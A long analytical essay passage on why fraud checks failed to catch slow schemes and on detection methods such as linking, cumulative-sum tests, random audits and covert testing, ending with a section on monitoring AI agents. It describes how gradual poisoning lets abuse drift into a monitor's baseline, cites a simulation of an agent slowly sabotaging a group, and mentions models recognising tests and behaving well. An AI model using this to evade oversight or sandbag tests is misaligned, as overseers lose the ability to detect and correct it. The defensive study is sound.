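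Operators also relied on checks for more than the checks could establish. This explanation is easy to apply too broadly, because one can describe any wrong verdict as the right answer to some narrower question. A stricter test is whether the scheme would still have worked if the check had done what it was designed to do without error.

A perfect matcher would not have stopped the Content ID scheme, because matching a recording doesn't establish who owns it. An AI model with a perfect filter for harmful requests would still have helped the North Korean workers with their code. Perfect face matching in California and Massachusetts would have passed the same people, and so would perfect background checks on drivers. Perfect document checks would have stopped more people, because most of the licences that mattered were forgeries. A check that recognised every forgery would have caught Jaklitsch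 and many of the drivers, though not those who used a victim's unaltered licence.

The explanation does not account for Shanghai or the music services. The liveness check tested for a live person and the services screened for bots, so both checked for roughly the right thing but got the wrong result.

A narrow question also doesn't explain why these schemes lasted so long. It can explain why Content ID accepted the first thousand stolen songs, but YouTube and AdRev could have learned from complaints about those songs before accepting the next 49,000.

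### Evidence in different hands

Sometimes no single organisation had enough evidence to recognise the scheme. Smith's is the best example, because the evidence was split among the distributors, the streaming services, the MLC and a Manhattan firm that issued debit cards. The US Department of Justice alleges in its indictment that Smith gave the card firm dozens of invented names and said they were his employees. The firm may have been able to see that these "employees" were buying a lot of music subscriptions, but it had no reason to know whose songs they played.

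The dating-app studio that used Claude also fits this pattern, since Anthropic could read the conversations but did not handle the payments. The Shanghai case may fit too, since the identity platform had the faces and the tax authority had the invoices, although both belonged to the state and could presumably have shared their data.

This explanation mostly fails in Massachusetts. Dupont writes that the companies generally recorded the device, location and internet address behind each new account, and whether another driver had referred it. Barbosa's notes also listed many email addresses that followed the same pattern, at least one of which was used to open an account with a delivery company. A single company could have compared all of these details.

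The division of evidence among organisations also fails to explain the Content ID case, because AdRev had the complaints, the contract and the strange changes of bank details in its own files. In California, the bank held the evidence about addresses, but ID.me identified Jaklitsch without it. Smith's scheme was spread over many organisations, but YouTube Music had enough of his plays to recognise the pattern from its own data.

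### Missing and misleading feedback

An operator can't see that its checks are failing unless it later finds out whether what it approved was genuine. Such confirmation was scarce in the Shanghai and streaming cases, where the victims had little chance of noticing the schemes. Anthropic, too, rarely learns whether someone who got help with a job application was who they claimed to be.

The drivers' victims eventually found out from tax forms that arrived the following year. Late discovery by victims doesn't explain the Content ID case, because confirmed false claims reached AdRev from the first month and kept coming. It also fits the California case poorly, because ID.me seems to have identified Jaklitsch within about three months, whether or not any victim had complained.

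Feedback can also mislead, as when a delivery company apologised for closing a false driver's account.

### Warnings about songs and accounts

In four of the cases, people raised concerns but the abuse continued. The operator usually dealt only with the individual item. AdRev corrected the disputed claim, a ride-hailing company closed the account, and services took down the song. Each response was reasonable for an isolated error, but MediaMuv kept its other songs, and the driver whose account was closed in December 2019 apparently moved to another account.

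Smith's first distributor had the authority to act without proof that would satisfy a court. Its terms let it decide in its "sole discretion" what counted as manipulation, according to the US Department of Justice. It warned him in March 2018 but was still dealing with him in October.

In California, the delay came after the operator had identified a person. The investigation began in December 2020, and the arrest came a year later. In the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the sentence, Quentin Heiden, an official in the Labor Department's inspector general's office, nevertheless said that "prompt action by federal law enforcement" had curtailed the scheme. Some of that year may have been necessary, since investigators had to show that Jaklitsch controlled the addresses and cards. Uber also watched the driver group for a time to help map its network. An open investigation can be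 a good reason to delay an arrest, but it is a weaker reason to keep paying claims.

Nothing suggests that anyone ignored a warning in the Shanghai case. Anthropic has not said whether it had warnings about the North Korean workers before the reports that led it to their accounts.

### Who bore the loss

An organisation that doesn't lose money to a fraud has less reason to look for it. Content ID is the clearest example, because AdRev earned a commission on the stolen songs. In streaming, other musicians bore most of the loss. In California, the state was distributing mostly federal money through the programme that Jaklitsch used most.

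But weak incentives can't explain why services that shared the same payment system behaved differently. One of them, probably Spotify, acted against Smith in 2019, while his bots were still active on YouTube Music in 2023. The delivery company that paid referral bonuses to nonexistent drivers was losing its own money. In Shanghai, the state that ran the check also stood to lose the tax. Anthropic didn't pay the North Korean workers' wages, but it had a reputation to protect, so its incentives are harder to judge.

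None of the six causes fits every case. Operators' inadequate response to warnings seems to have prolonged the schemes most, because it accounts for several years in the Content ID and streaming cases.

### Why most alarms are false when fraud is rare

It is easier to understand why people ignore an alarm when most alarms are false. Suppose a benefits office receives one million applications and 180 are fraudulent, the number Jaklitsch is known to have filed. A test catches 90% of the fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

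- True alarms: 90% of 180 = 162
- False alarms: 1% of 999,820 = about 10,000
- Share of alarms that are right: 162 out of about 10,160 = 1.6%

Staff would investigate about 62 honest people for each fraudulent application they found. At ten minutes per alarm, this would take nearly 1,700 hours, and reviewers who kept finding honest people might start to approve cases without much thought. For half of the alarms to be correct, the test could flag only about one honest applicant in 6,200.

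The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all applications that are fraudulent. The same test looks very different when fraud is common:

| Fraudulent applications per million | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 (0.018%) | 162 | 9,998 | 1.6% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 240,000 (24%) | 216,000 | 7,600 | 97% |

The bottom row is closest to California in 2020. EDD later classed 24% of the payments in the emergency programme for the self-employed as fraud. This figure is a share of money, not applications, but it suggests that EDD struggled mainly with the number of cases to review rather than with false alarms.

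The middle row may be closer to the current situation. In a U.S. Department of Justice announcement about another fraudster, EDD's director, Nancy Farias, said that over 99% of EDD's benefit payments are now free of criminal fraud. The true fraud rate could be higher than that implies, because nobody can count the fraud that EDD hasn't recognised. If about 1% of applications are fraudulent, a test as good as the invented one would flag slightly more legitimate applications than fraudulent ones.

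The calculation also treats the 180 applications as unrelated, although one man filed them all. A reviewer who checked the alarms in random order would reach one of his after about 60 alarms on average. If that reviewer then looked for the same face in other applications, they might find the remaining 179. A reviewer who only refused the application would have to find each of the others separately.

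### Monitors that learn from recent data

Many monitors learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm when something differs from it. Normal activity changes as people buy new phones or listen to different music, so operators regularly retrain these monitors on recent data. *METANOIA* (2025), a paper on detecting intruders in computer systems, warns that without an adjustment like this, such changes can cause an unacceptable number of false alarms.

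When a monitor is retrained, abuse that raised no alarm goes into the new training data as an example of normal activity. The retrained monitor then lets slightly more abuse through, and some of that goes into the next set of training data.

Suppose a monitor flags any week in which activity is more than 10% above the previous week's. Abuse that grows by 8% a week never raises an alarm, yet after a year it is about 55 times its original size. A monitor that compared each week with a fixed starting point would have flagged the abuse in the second week of growth, but it would also have flagged every honest musician who slowly became popular.

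The best-known experiments on this problem come from network security. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector for floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline. The detector used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few patterns behind most of the variation in the data. It treated traffic that fitted those patterns as normal and flagged the remainder if it was large enough.

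The team used measurements from Abilene, a research network with 12 hubs across the United States. When trained on clean data, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated attacks. They then added meaningless traffic to the week of training data so that the detector would treat large swings as normal. When this raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the detector missed 28% of later attacks.

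The researchers also spread the extra traffic over several weeks, retraining the detector each week on the previous week's data. Before retraining, the detector discarded any five-minute period it had flagged, which should have kept the training data clean. With traffic growing by only 5% a week, the detector was missing half of the attacks after three weeks. Getting the same result in a single week took an increase of about 18%. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) had already summarised the three-week result.

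The multi-week test used simulated traffic because the real network changed so much that the detector often worked badly from one week to the next, even when nobody interfered. The exact numbers are therefore a poor guide to other systems. The changes in the real network also show how hard it can be to tell gradual abuse from ordinary change.

Rubinstein and colleagues built a new detector that gave less weight to extreme values. When traffic grew by 2% a week, it missed under 20% of attacks after ten weeks, compared with over 50% for the original. Faster growth eventually worked against the attacker, because the new detector detected and discarded more of the extra traffic. On clean data, it performed almost as well as the original.

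A later paper, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, derives mathematical limits on this kind of drift for one simple type of detector. An unrestricted attacker can mislead the detector, but limits on the attacker's share of the data and on the number of false alarms the operator tolerates can make this arbitrarily difficult.

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested neural networks that monitor industrial equipment. On a widely used set of real measurements, their detector withstood gradual interference for all ten relevant attacks, even though they assumed the attacker knew everything about it. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020), however, reports that an attacker could still compromise such detectors in some cases, even though they were trained only on data that had raised no alarm.

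Physics limits what a pump or a water tank can do, which may help explain the good results. Nothing comparable limits how people listen to music or apply for jobs, so a monitor of human behaviour could be easier to mislead.

*Online AutoML* (2026) found that software for detecting changes in data rarely revealed tampering. When the researchers gave some training examples the wrong label, none of the software's alarms coincided with the altered examples. When they added noise instead, there was little overlap, and in one test only 1 of 24 alarms coincided with an altered example. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) notes that people can inspect only the most unusual cases, but it also found that adding more misleading examples sometimes made a detector more sensitive.

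Wrong labels matter because a monitor may keep learning from them. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) notes that some systems store old examples and reuse them at every update, so a single corrupted example can have a lasting effect. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) cites a malware detector that got worse as it retrained on its own unverified verdicts. The delivery company's mistaken apology could cause similar harm if the company used its past decisions as training data.

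No public evidence shows that this kind of drift prolonged any of the six schemes, because none of the operators has published how it retrained its monitors. It is most plausible in the streaming case. By 2023 Smith's bots generated millions of plays a day, so a service that learned normal listening from recent plays would have learned partly from his. The experiments also involve attackers who try to mislead the detector, often with detailed knowledge of it, whereas Smith only needed to keep his bots running.

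### Would people have done better?

Comparing these systems with a perfect one is unfair if the realistic alternative was an overworked clerk. People approved or excused much of the abuse. AdRev's executives accepted MediaMuv's explanations, and editors published articles by Iranian authors who did not exist. In California, much of the fraud in 2020 came before ID.me began work there in October. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a Sacramento man named Gulley filed false claims for supposedly self-employed people from July to September that year.

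A clerk who handled two of Jaklitsch's claims would have recognised his wig the second time, but few clerks would have had that chance. He filed four claims on one day in December 2020. If EDD had divided its work at random among 100 clerks (an invented number), the chance that any clerk saw at least two of the four would have been about 6%. Automated checks at least left a record of his face, which ID.me could search once it had built a tool for that.

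Human review looks better for Content ID. One person at another firm became suspicious after looking up MediaMuv's phone number and Facebook page, which took no special skill. AdRev also had only one client to check, rather than thousands of separate applicants.

### When speed or delay was reasonable

Emergency programmes had a good reason to accept some fraud, because millions of people had lost their income and a wrongly delayed payment could mean unpaid rent. Farias blames weaknesses in the federal programme for the nationwide fraud. EDD has an interest in blaming the programme instead of its own controls, but relying on people's word about their earnings did make fraud much easier.

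The argument justifies paying quickly more than it justifies failing to check again afterwards, and it covers only one of the six cases. The driver scheme began before the pandemic, and Content ID was ten years old when MediaMuv signed up.

Outside emergencies, an operator may be right to wait for more evidence before cutting off somebody's income, because most of the warning signs can have innocent explanations. But the case for waiting weakens as evidence builds up. In October 2018 Smith's distributor had reports from several services. AdRev had received hundreds of corrections from a single firm. Caution toward honest users can explain a delay of weeks or perhaps months, but hardly one of several years.

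### The schemes nobody has found

All of this evidence comes from exposed schemes, which may differ from the ones still running. Suppose 100 schemes start on the same day. Half are careless, with a 20% chance of discovery each month, and half are careful, with a 1% chance. After two years, investigators will have found nearly all of the careless schemes and about 11 of the careful ones. Someone who studied only the exposed schemes would conclude that more than 80% of schemes are careless, even though almost all of the 40 or so still running would be careful.

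The bias affects the causes as well as the durations. Most of the cases involved a shared face, phone or bank account that could have linked the acts earlier. This is partly because investigators use such links to find schemes and prove them in court. A fraudster who left no links would be missing from the tables, so the tables can't show how often linking would work.

A phone called "iPhone de Priscila Barbosa" is an obvious clue now that we know who Barbosa is. But nobody has published how many honest drivers opened an account that spring on a phone named after a spouse or a previous owner, so it is unknown how many of them a check for mismatched names would have flagged.

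The scale of China's invoice fraud suggests how small the sample is. *China steps up fight against tax-related crimes* (Li, 2026) reports that the authorities identified more than 7.38 million false VAT invoices in two years and inspected over 130,000 companies. There is no public figure for how many of those companies had passed a face check with a forged video. Yicai Global's *Tax, Finance Experts Suspected as Shanghai Cracks USD830 Million Fake Invoices Case* (2022) describes another Shanghai case, with invoices worth 5.6 billion yuan, about 11 times the face value in the earlier one. Regulators found it by analysing data from across the tax system, a method that might also catch companies whose owners had passed the identity check honestly.

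The tables also leave out schemes that monitoring stopped quickly, because a scheme had to last for months to be included. They therefore omit Anthropic's automatic ban of two North Korean accounts in 2024 and any fraudster whom ID.me refused on the first attempt. Without a count of such successes, the cases can show how monitoring failed but not how often it fails.

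## How slow exploitation can be detected, and at what cost

Looking for repeated faces, phones and bank accounts is the most direct way to find slow exploitation, but it misses anyone who avoids reusing them. Operators therefore also need other evidence, including small rises in suspicious activity, random checks of accepted cases and complaints from victims.

### Linking by phone, address or bank account

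A linking system connects any two accounts that share a detail and groups connected accounts into clusters. Staff review the clusters that look odd. The ten Massachusetts delivery accounts opened from one internet address would have formed such a cluster.

Requiring two shared details reduces false alarms. Suppose that among a million honest accounts, 1% share a phone with another account and 1% share a bank account. If the two kinds of sharing were unrelated, a system that flagged either would flag nearly 20,000 honest accounts, while one that required both would flag only 100. Couples often share both, so the second number would be higher in practice, but it could not exceed 10,000.

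Clusters can also grow too large to be useful. One library computer may connect hundreds of strangers, and each of them shares an address with somebody else. An operator can ignore details that many people share, but this also helps a fraudster who uses a library computer.

Recent evidence on linking comes from the US federal online marketplace for subsidised health insurance, run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported preliminary results in *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025). It found that nearly 68,000 Social Security numbers had each been used to get more than a year's worth of subsidised coverage within the 2024 plan year, up from over 29,000 in 2023.

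CMS told the auditors that it allows repeated numbers so that the real holder can still enrol after an identity theft or a typing error. This is a good reason to accept the second application, but a weaker reason to subsidise both without finding out which is genuine. California's marketplace displays a warning about possible duplicates before an application is submitted, according to GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026).

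The same report found phone numbers and email addresses that each appeared on many people's applications. Some were apparently dummies, and others seemed to belong to insurance agents or brokers. CMS had also noticed agents who submitted more than 800 enrolments in a day, or one every 36 seconds over an eight-hour shift, which suggested that several people were sharing a login. In March 2024, CMS made agents confirm their identity every 12 hours instead of every 30 days, and the number of sessions per agent fell sharply. But confirmed complaints about unauthorised enrolments and plan switches kept rising through 2025, so the fall in sessions is weak evidence that fraud decreased.

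A fraudster can respond to linking by using a different phone for every account, and the extra cost may be too small to deter them. In Massachusetts, a separate $100 phone would have raised the cost of materials for a false driver account from roughly $135 to $235, still less than a week's rent for a ride-hailing account.

NIST recommends checking how long an applicant's phone service or email account has existed. This check might have exposed some of the many phone numbers Jaklitsch registered in other people's names. Honest people also get new numbers, so a recent one should lead to further checks rather than a refusal.

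### Searching for a repeated face

A one-to-many comparison links accounts by face. With one million people enrolled and a one-in-a-million chance that any two strangers match, each search returns one false hit on average (1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000). About 63% of searches for honest newcomers would return at least one false hit, and an office with 10,000 new applicants a day would get about 10,000 false hits daily. Comparing all enrolled people with one another would take about 500 billion comparisons and produce 500,000 false pairs.

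A large system therefore needs a much lower false match rate. ID.me said its search would have flagged 8 in every 10,000 attempts. If each search covered all 20.9 million accounts, then even if every flag was false, two strangers matched in at most about 4 of every 100 billion comparisons. Such a strict threshold may miss some people who have enrolled twice.

The best algorithms now handle this compromise well on good photographs. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from NEC, a Japanese company, missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a threshold where one search in 1,000 produced a false match. At that rate, the office with 10,000 applicants a day would have about ten false matches to review daily, which would take less than two hours at ten minutes each.

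Face recognition becomes less accurate with older pictures and larger databases. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, 45 of 105 algorithms were more than 99% accurate at searching 1.6 million police mugshots. Only three were still that accurate when there were three million pictures and the photographs being compared were taken at least 12 years apart.

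The time gap may have mattered more than the number of pictures. In an older NIST test, enrolling ten times as many people multiplied missed matches by only about 1.2, while searches with webcam images failed around three times as often as those with better photographs (SecureIDNews' *NIST*). An office that relies on applicants' selfies therefore can't assume it will get the results laboratories get with mugshots.

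A face search also finds only repeated faces, so it would have been useless in Shanghai if each video showed a different victim. Even a correct match doesn't prove fraud, since someone may have opened a second account after forgetting the password to the first. False matches are more likely between relatives. Staff should check the names and other evidence before refusing anybody.

### Adding up small increases

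A cumulative sum test needs only a count of events, so it can be used even when the accounts share nothing that would link them. If an operator normally records 10 suspicious events a week, such as disputed claims, and a new scheme adds an average of 2 more, the increase is hard to see because 12 is an ordinary number for a single week.

One option is an alarm that goes off in any week with at least 20 events. Honest activity would trigger it about once in 290 weeks, but the scheme would run for about 47 weeks on average before triggering it.

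The cumulative test keeps a running total, S, and updates it each week using the number of events, x:

S = max(0, S + x − k)

Here k is an allowance slightly above the normal average. A week with more than k events raises the total, S, and a week with fewer lowers it, though never below zero. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold, h. To detect a rise from 10 events a week to 12, the best k is (12 − 10) / ln(12/10), or about 10.97. Setting h at about 18.4 gives roughly the same false alarm rate as the weekly alarm.

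In this invented example, the alarm goes off in the ninth week, although no single week comes close to 20 events:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events (x) | 12 | 9 | 15 | 13 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 12 | 15 |
| Running total (S) | 1.03 | 0 | 4.03 | 6.06 | 9.09 | 9.12 | 14.15 | 15.18 | 19.21 |

The example slightly favors the cumulative test because it happens to average 13 events a week. With an average of 12, the test takes about 17 weeks to detect the scheme. By then the scheme has caused about 34 extra events, compared with 94 under the weekly alarm.

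These waiting times are approximations for Poisson counts, which are counts of independent events that occur at a steady average rate. Knoth's *pois.cusum.arl* documents software that calculates the waiting times by modelling how the running total moves from one value to the next. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) cautions that it is unclear how well many such tests perform when a change affects more than the average.

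Lowering k or h speeds up detection but causes more false alarms, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) explains for systems that monitor the data entering a machine learning model. A classical theorem, which *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) restates, shows that no other rule has a shorter worst-case average delay for a given false alarm rate. The guarantee holds only if the operator knows how events behave both before and after the change, and operators rarely know what a new scheme will look like.

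The weekly alarm is better at detecting sudden, large abuse. If events doubled to 20 a week, it would go off after about two weeks, slightly sooner than the cumulative test. An operator can run both, but this would produce a few more false alarms.

Legitimate growth also makes the cumulative test give more false alarms. If new customers raised the normal average from 10 to 11, the test would give a false alarm about once a year instead of once every five and a half years. Updating the average regularly would solve this, but it would also let gradual abuse become part of the baseline.

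False alarms multiply when an operator runs many tests at once. One false alarm every 290 weeks is negligible for a single count, but a distributor that ran a separate test on each of 10,000 musicians would get about 34 a week. A patient fraudster could also delay detection by adding only one event every two weeks. The scheme would then last about two years on average, though it would earn less.

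### Random audits of accepted cases

None of these methods reveals how much fraud an operator is missing. A random audit can. The operator selects accepted cases by lot and investigates them more thoroughly than the gatekeeper did. Let f be the share of accepted cases that are fraudulent and d the chance that an audit recognises a fraudulent one. The chance that n audits find at least one is then:

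1 − (1 − fd)^n

If 0.1% of accepted cases are fraudulent and an audit recognises 80% of them, the operator needs about 3,740 audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Fraudulent share of accepted cases (f) | Audit sensitivity (d) | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 373 |
| 0.1% | 80% | About 3,740 |
| 0.018% | 80% | About 20,800 |
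| 0.1% | 5% | About 59,900 |

The third row uses the base rate from the earlier example, 180 fraudulent applications in a million. The size of the organisation hardly affects the number of audits needed, so an office with ten million accepted cases needs about as many as one with a million.

Sensitivity is harder to determine. An auditor who re-examined Jaklitsch's selfie and licence would probably have reached the same conclusion as ID.me, since the two matched. A useful audit needs evidence the gatekeeper didn't use, such as the state's record of the licence or a call to the person named on it, on a phone number from an older file.

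Auditing only flagged cases can't replace this, because the false acceptances are among the unflagged cases, which nobody checked. If staff investigate 500 flagged claims and find that 400 are fraudulent, they learn that 80% of the flags were right. They don't learn whether the unflagged claims include 50 more frauds or 50,000, because the results for the 500 would be the same either way.

The operator can still audit risky cases more often, as long as every accepted case has some chance of selection and the calculation corrects for the unequal chances. Repeating the audits shows whether fraud is growing, though not necessarily why. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) notes that statisticians distinguish a change in a model's performance from a change in the cases it receives. If audits find more fraud this year, the gatekeeper may have got worse,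 or more fraudsters may have applied.

At an hour each, 3,740 random audits would take two people about a year, and all but about four of the people audited would be honest. The burden on them is small if payments continue during the audit and the auditor needs only a phone call, but much greater if the office suspends benefits until someone finds a birth certificate. Fraudsters can't learn to avoid random selection, as they can with fixed alert thresholds.

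Some operators already have the records needed for an audit. Agents on the federal marketplace must keep proof that each customer agreed to their actions, but GAO found that CMS does not routinely review it. Two organisations told GAO that such documents are easy to forge, so a good audit would also ask customers whether they agreed.

### Covert tests with invented applicants

In covert testing, an operator or outside auditor submits false applications and checks whether the gatekeeper accepts them. Because the testers know the applicants don't exist, they can recognise a false acceptance without waiting for a confirmed outcome.

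GAO has tested the federal health insurance marketplace this way. According to GAO's *APTC Fraud Risk Management*, the testers behaved as ordinary consumers would, and some of their applicants had Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. The marketplace mainly compares applications with government records and asks for documents, so it isn't an AI gatekeeper in the sense used here, but the same method would work on one.

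The marketplace approved all four applicants for 2024, and the government paid about $2,350 a month in subsidies for them. The marketplace had asked some of them for documents, which GAO never sent. The Washington Times reported that in one case the marketplace approved an income based on documents that did not exist. Of 20 applicants for 2025, the marketplace approved 19 and later cancelled coverage for one. The other 18 still had coverage in September 2025, at a cost of over $10,000 a month.

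These results, published in December 2025, appear to be the latest. In July 2026 GAO still described the investigation as ongoing. It also reported that brokers had submitted applications for two invented people with invalid numbers despite a newer safeguard, a three-way call between the broker, the customer and the marketplace.

GAO warns that its results do not apply to enrolment in general. The auditors designed the applicants and submitted only a few, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of the programme's roughly 19.5 million enrolments were false. But a small test can be informative when nearly every attempt succeeds. If the marketplace had a 50% chance of stopping each application, the chance of at least 19 out of 20 getting through would be about 1 in 50,000.

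Similar tests could have revealed weaknesses in the earlier cases. Two applications with the same face and different names would have shown that ID.me did not search for duplicates in 2020. A request to register songs without evidence of ownership would have tested AdRev's checks at almost no cost.

Covert testing is cheap and inconveniences few honest users, but testers can try only the tricks they think of. They also need legal permission and a way to reverse any payments, and somebody has to act on the results. GAO got similar results from its tests for 2014 to 2016, and CMS had not updated its assessment of the marketplace's fraud risks since 2018.

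### Reports from victims and tax forms

Victims sometimes recognise a fraud that looks normal to the operator. CMS received about 275,000 complaints in 2024 from people who said someone had enrolled them or changed their insurance without consent. Organisations told GAO that some may have found out only when they needed medical care, or when the tax agency asked them to account for a subsidy they had never requested.

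The marketplace has a procedure for confirming these complaints. According to HHS, the federal health department, call centre staff log each complaint and transfer it to a casework system overnight. If the insurer finds that the enrolment was probably unauthorised, it can cancel the policy back to its start date. The customer then gets a corrected tax form, and CMS can recover the subsidy. ASPE, the department's policy research office, reports that CMS cancelled coverage for 250,000 people enrolled without consent in 2025 and identified 200,000 unauthorised plan switches.

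A large scheme usually produces some complaints, even if each victim is unlikely to complain. If each of 2,000 victims has a 1% chance of complaining, the operator would expect 20 complaints. It will probably miss the pattern if 20 different employees each correct one account. If it instead counts complaints by agent, device or bank account, it can run a cumulative test on the counts.

Notices help only if they reach the right person. When a customer's contact details change, CMS sends its new eligibility notice only to the new address. A dishonest broker who changes the email address can therefore keep the customer from finding out. Sending the notice to both addresses would be a cheap improvement, although some old addresses no longer work.

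Operators can also check with the customer before acting. Marketplaces in California, Georgia and New Mexico send customers one-time passcodes to give to an agent they want to authorise. Officials in two of these states said unauthorised enrolment was not a significant problem there, but GAO's sample was too small to prove that the passcodes were responsible. A passcode also provides little protection if the agent entered the phone number it is sent to.

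NIST requires identity services to give victims a way to report fraud, and to tell the agencies that rely on them about suspected and confirmed cases. It says organisations should minimise the data they share in this way and put it through a privacy and legal review.

None of this is much use in cases like Smith's, where the victims could not tell that anything was wrong.

### Rules that force a decision

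An escalation rule sets in advance what an operator must do after a set number of warnings. For example, AdRev could have had a rule that after three confirmed false claims, a client could not register more songs until it proved that it owned 20 songs chosen at random from its catalogue. MediaMuv would probably have triggered this rule within months, and nearly all of the 20 songs would have been stolen. Even if only 10% of its catalogue had been stolen, a sample of 20 would have had an 88% chance of including at least one stolen song.

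Such a rule works only if the operator counts warnings by client rather than by song. It also helps to set a deadline and give the decision to someone who doesn't earn a commission from the client.

An honest client with a large catalogue would also trigger the rule. With 50,000 songs and an error rate of 0.1%, it would have 50 mistakes. The first response should therefore be to ask for proof, and only clients who can't provide it should have their accounts closed. Rivals might file false complaints to get a competitor suspended, which is a reason to count only confirmed ones. The person behind a suspended account may return under another name, so escalation depends partly on linking accounts run by the same person.

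CMS took a stronger step in August 2024, when it cut off two private enrolment websites from customer data because of "anomalous activity", before finishing its investigation (Appleby 2024, KFF Health News). By then it had received more than 200,000 complaints about unauthorised enrolments and plan changes in six months, though not all concerned the two sites. Suspension can stop further harm quickly, but it also affects honest agents and customers using the same service.

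None of the operators in the earlier cases seems to have published an escalation rule or measured the effects of one. The main argument for such rules is how many years passed after the first warnings about MediaMuv and Smith.

### When enforcement removes honest people

An operator under pressure to act may also penalise legitimate users. On August 31, 2026, CMS cancelled about 315,000 enrolments covering more than 760,000 people, saying it had confirmed that the enrolments were unauthorised. *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans, Trump Administration Has Added Some* (Appleby, 2026) cites insurance industry sources who say the agency has since reinstated a small number of people whose coverage it should not have cancelled. Others may discover the mistake only when they try to use their insurance.

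Supporters called the action long overdue, while some policy experts suspected that some of the people who lost coverage were genuine customers who hadn't opened a letter or answered a call. The number of wrongful cancellations is unknown. If 1% of the 760,000 cancellations were wrongful, about 7,600 people lost coverage by mistake.

CMS was reviewing another 419,000 sign-ups, and asked insurers to report by about mid-to-late November which of those customers had not responded. A missing response doesn't confirm that a customer was invented, because a real person who has moved won't answer a letter either. CMS could estimate its error rate by choosing a random sample of the cancelled enrolments and making a serious effort to find the people. The formula for random audits applies equally to wrongful refusals.

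NIST recommends this kind of balance. Its guidance on evaluating identity systems covers unintended harm to privacy and access as well as effects on fraud. NIST also requires a privacy risk assessment before an identity service introduces any fraud check. Of the methods here, face search probably needs the most scrutiny, because the operator must keep biometric data from millions of honest people to find a few repeat offenders.

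Honest applicants who are rejected need to know what went wrong to fix it, but a fraudster could use the same information to correct stolen data. NIST therefore tells identity services not to let unsuccessful applicants work out which of their details matched official records. A human reviewer can help honest applicants by asking for different evidence without revealing which detail failed.

### Monitoring AI models and agents

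AI companies can use versions of all these methods to monitor their customers and their own agents, but some of the assumptions fail.

Linking incidents depends on fairly stable identities, which customers' accounts do not always provide. An AI company can label its own agents, but thousands of copies of one model may run at once, and an update can change how they all behave overnight. Linking incidents by model version, instructions and project is therefore probably more useful than following one copy.

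The cumulative test assumes independent events. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, notes that prompts often depend on earlier answers, so a series of interactions is better understood as one connected process. Xie still recommends similar tests, adapted to dependent data, with alarms that could lead to an audit, human review or suspending a feature.

False alarms can be much more frequent when flags are not independent. Suppose an agent that hits a problem retries five times and produces five flags. An average of 10 flags a week then comes from two incidents, and four incidents are enough to reach 20 flags. The weekly alarm would give a false alarm about once every seven weeks instead of once every 290. Counting incidents instead of flags would help, if the company can tell which flags belong together.

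Researchers have proposed the cumulative test for several kinds of AI monitoring. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* would use it to track how far a model's behaviour has moved from that of the version its operator approved, with different levels of response. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies it within a single prompt, adding up how unpredictable the words are to find text that an attacker has computed to defeat the model's safeguards. The prompt-level method would probably not catch requests as ordinary as the North Korean workers'.

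In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) studied slow misbehaviour directly. They simulated five AI agents that learned from one another by exchanging answers to 50 questions, some of which had answers that changed over time. A monitor with a fixed baseline soon raised false alarms because the agents' behaviour changed as they learned. A second monitor mostly avoided them by comparing each step with the previous 200.

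The researchers then had one agent begin giving useless answers. The second monitor clearly detected the change when it happened over 10 steps. When the same change took 800 steps, the monitor's baseline moved with it, and the system mostly stayed within the normal range while the other agents became steadily less accurate. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor must either flag some legitimate learning or miss a slow enough attacker.

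The method was tested only in a simple simulation, where it used later observations to interpret earlier ones, which a live monitor could not do. It also measured the group as a whole, so an alarm would not identify the agent responsible. A company could reduce the problem by giving its agents the same private set of tasks every few months and comparing the results with the original ones. Staff would still have to decide which changes were improvements.

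Random audits of AI agents are easy to start, but their results are harder to interpret. If one record in a million showed sabotage and reviewers recognised 80% of such cases, a company would need to audit about 3.7 million records for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Other AI models could review that many. However, if the reviewing model always misses a certain kind of sabotage, more audits by that model won't find it.

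Confirmed outcomes are also scarce. A benefits office can ask a person whether they filed a claim, but a company has no equivalent way to learn an agent's purpose. Even if the company reruns the task and the behaviour recurs, the reason may remain unclear.

Covert tests may carry over best. A company can insert records of known misbehaviour among the real ones, then count how many the monitor flags and how many of those flags staff investigate. The company knows the right answers in advance, so it doesn't need to confirm them later. Offering an agent a chance to misbehave is less reliable, because a capable model may recognise the test and behave well.

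Escalation rules may be especially useful within AI companies. Pausing an agent delays the company's own work, so staff have a reason to treat each incident as an isolated error. A company could decide in advance after how many unexplained incidents it would restrict an agent's access, and let someone outside the project decide when to restore it.
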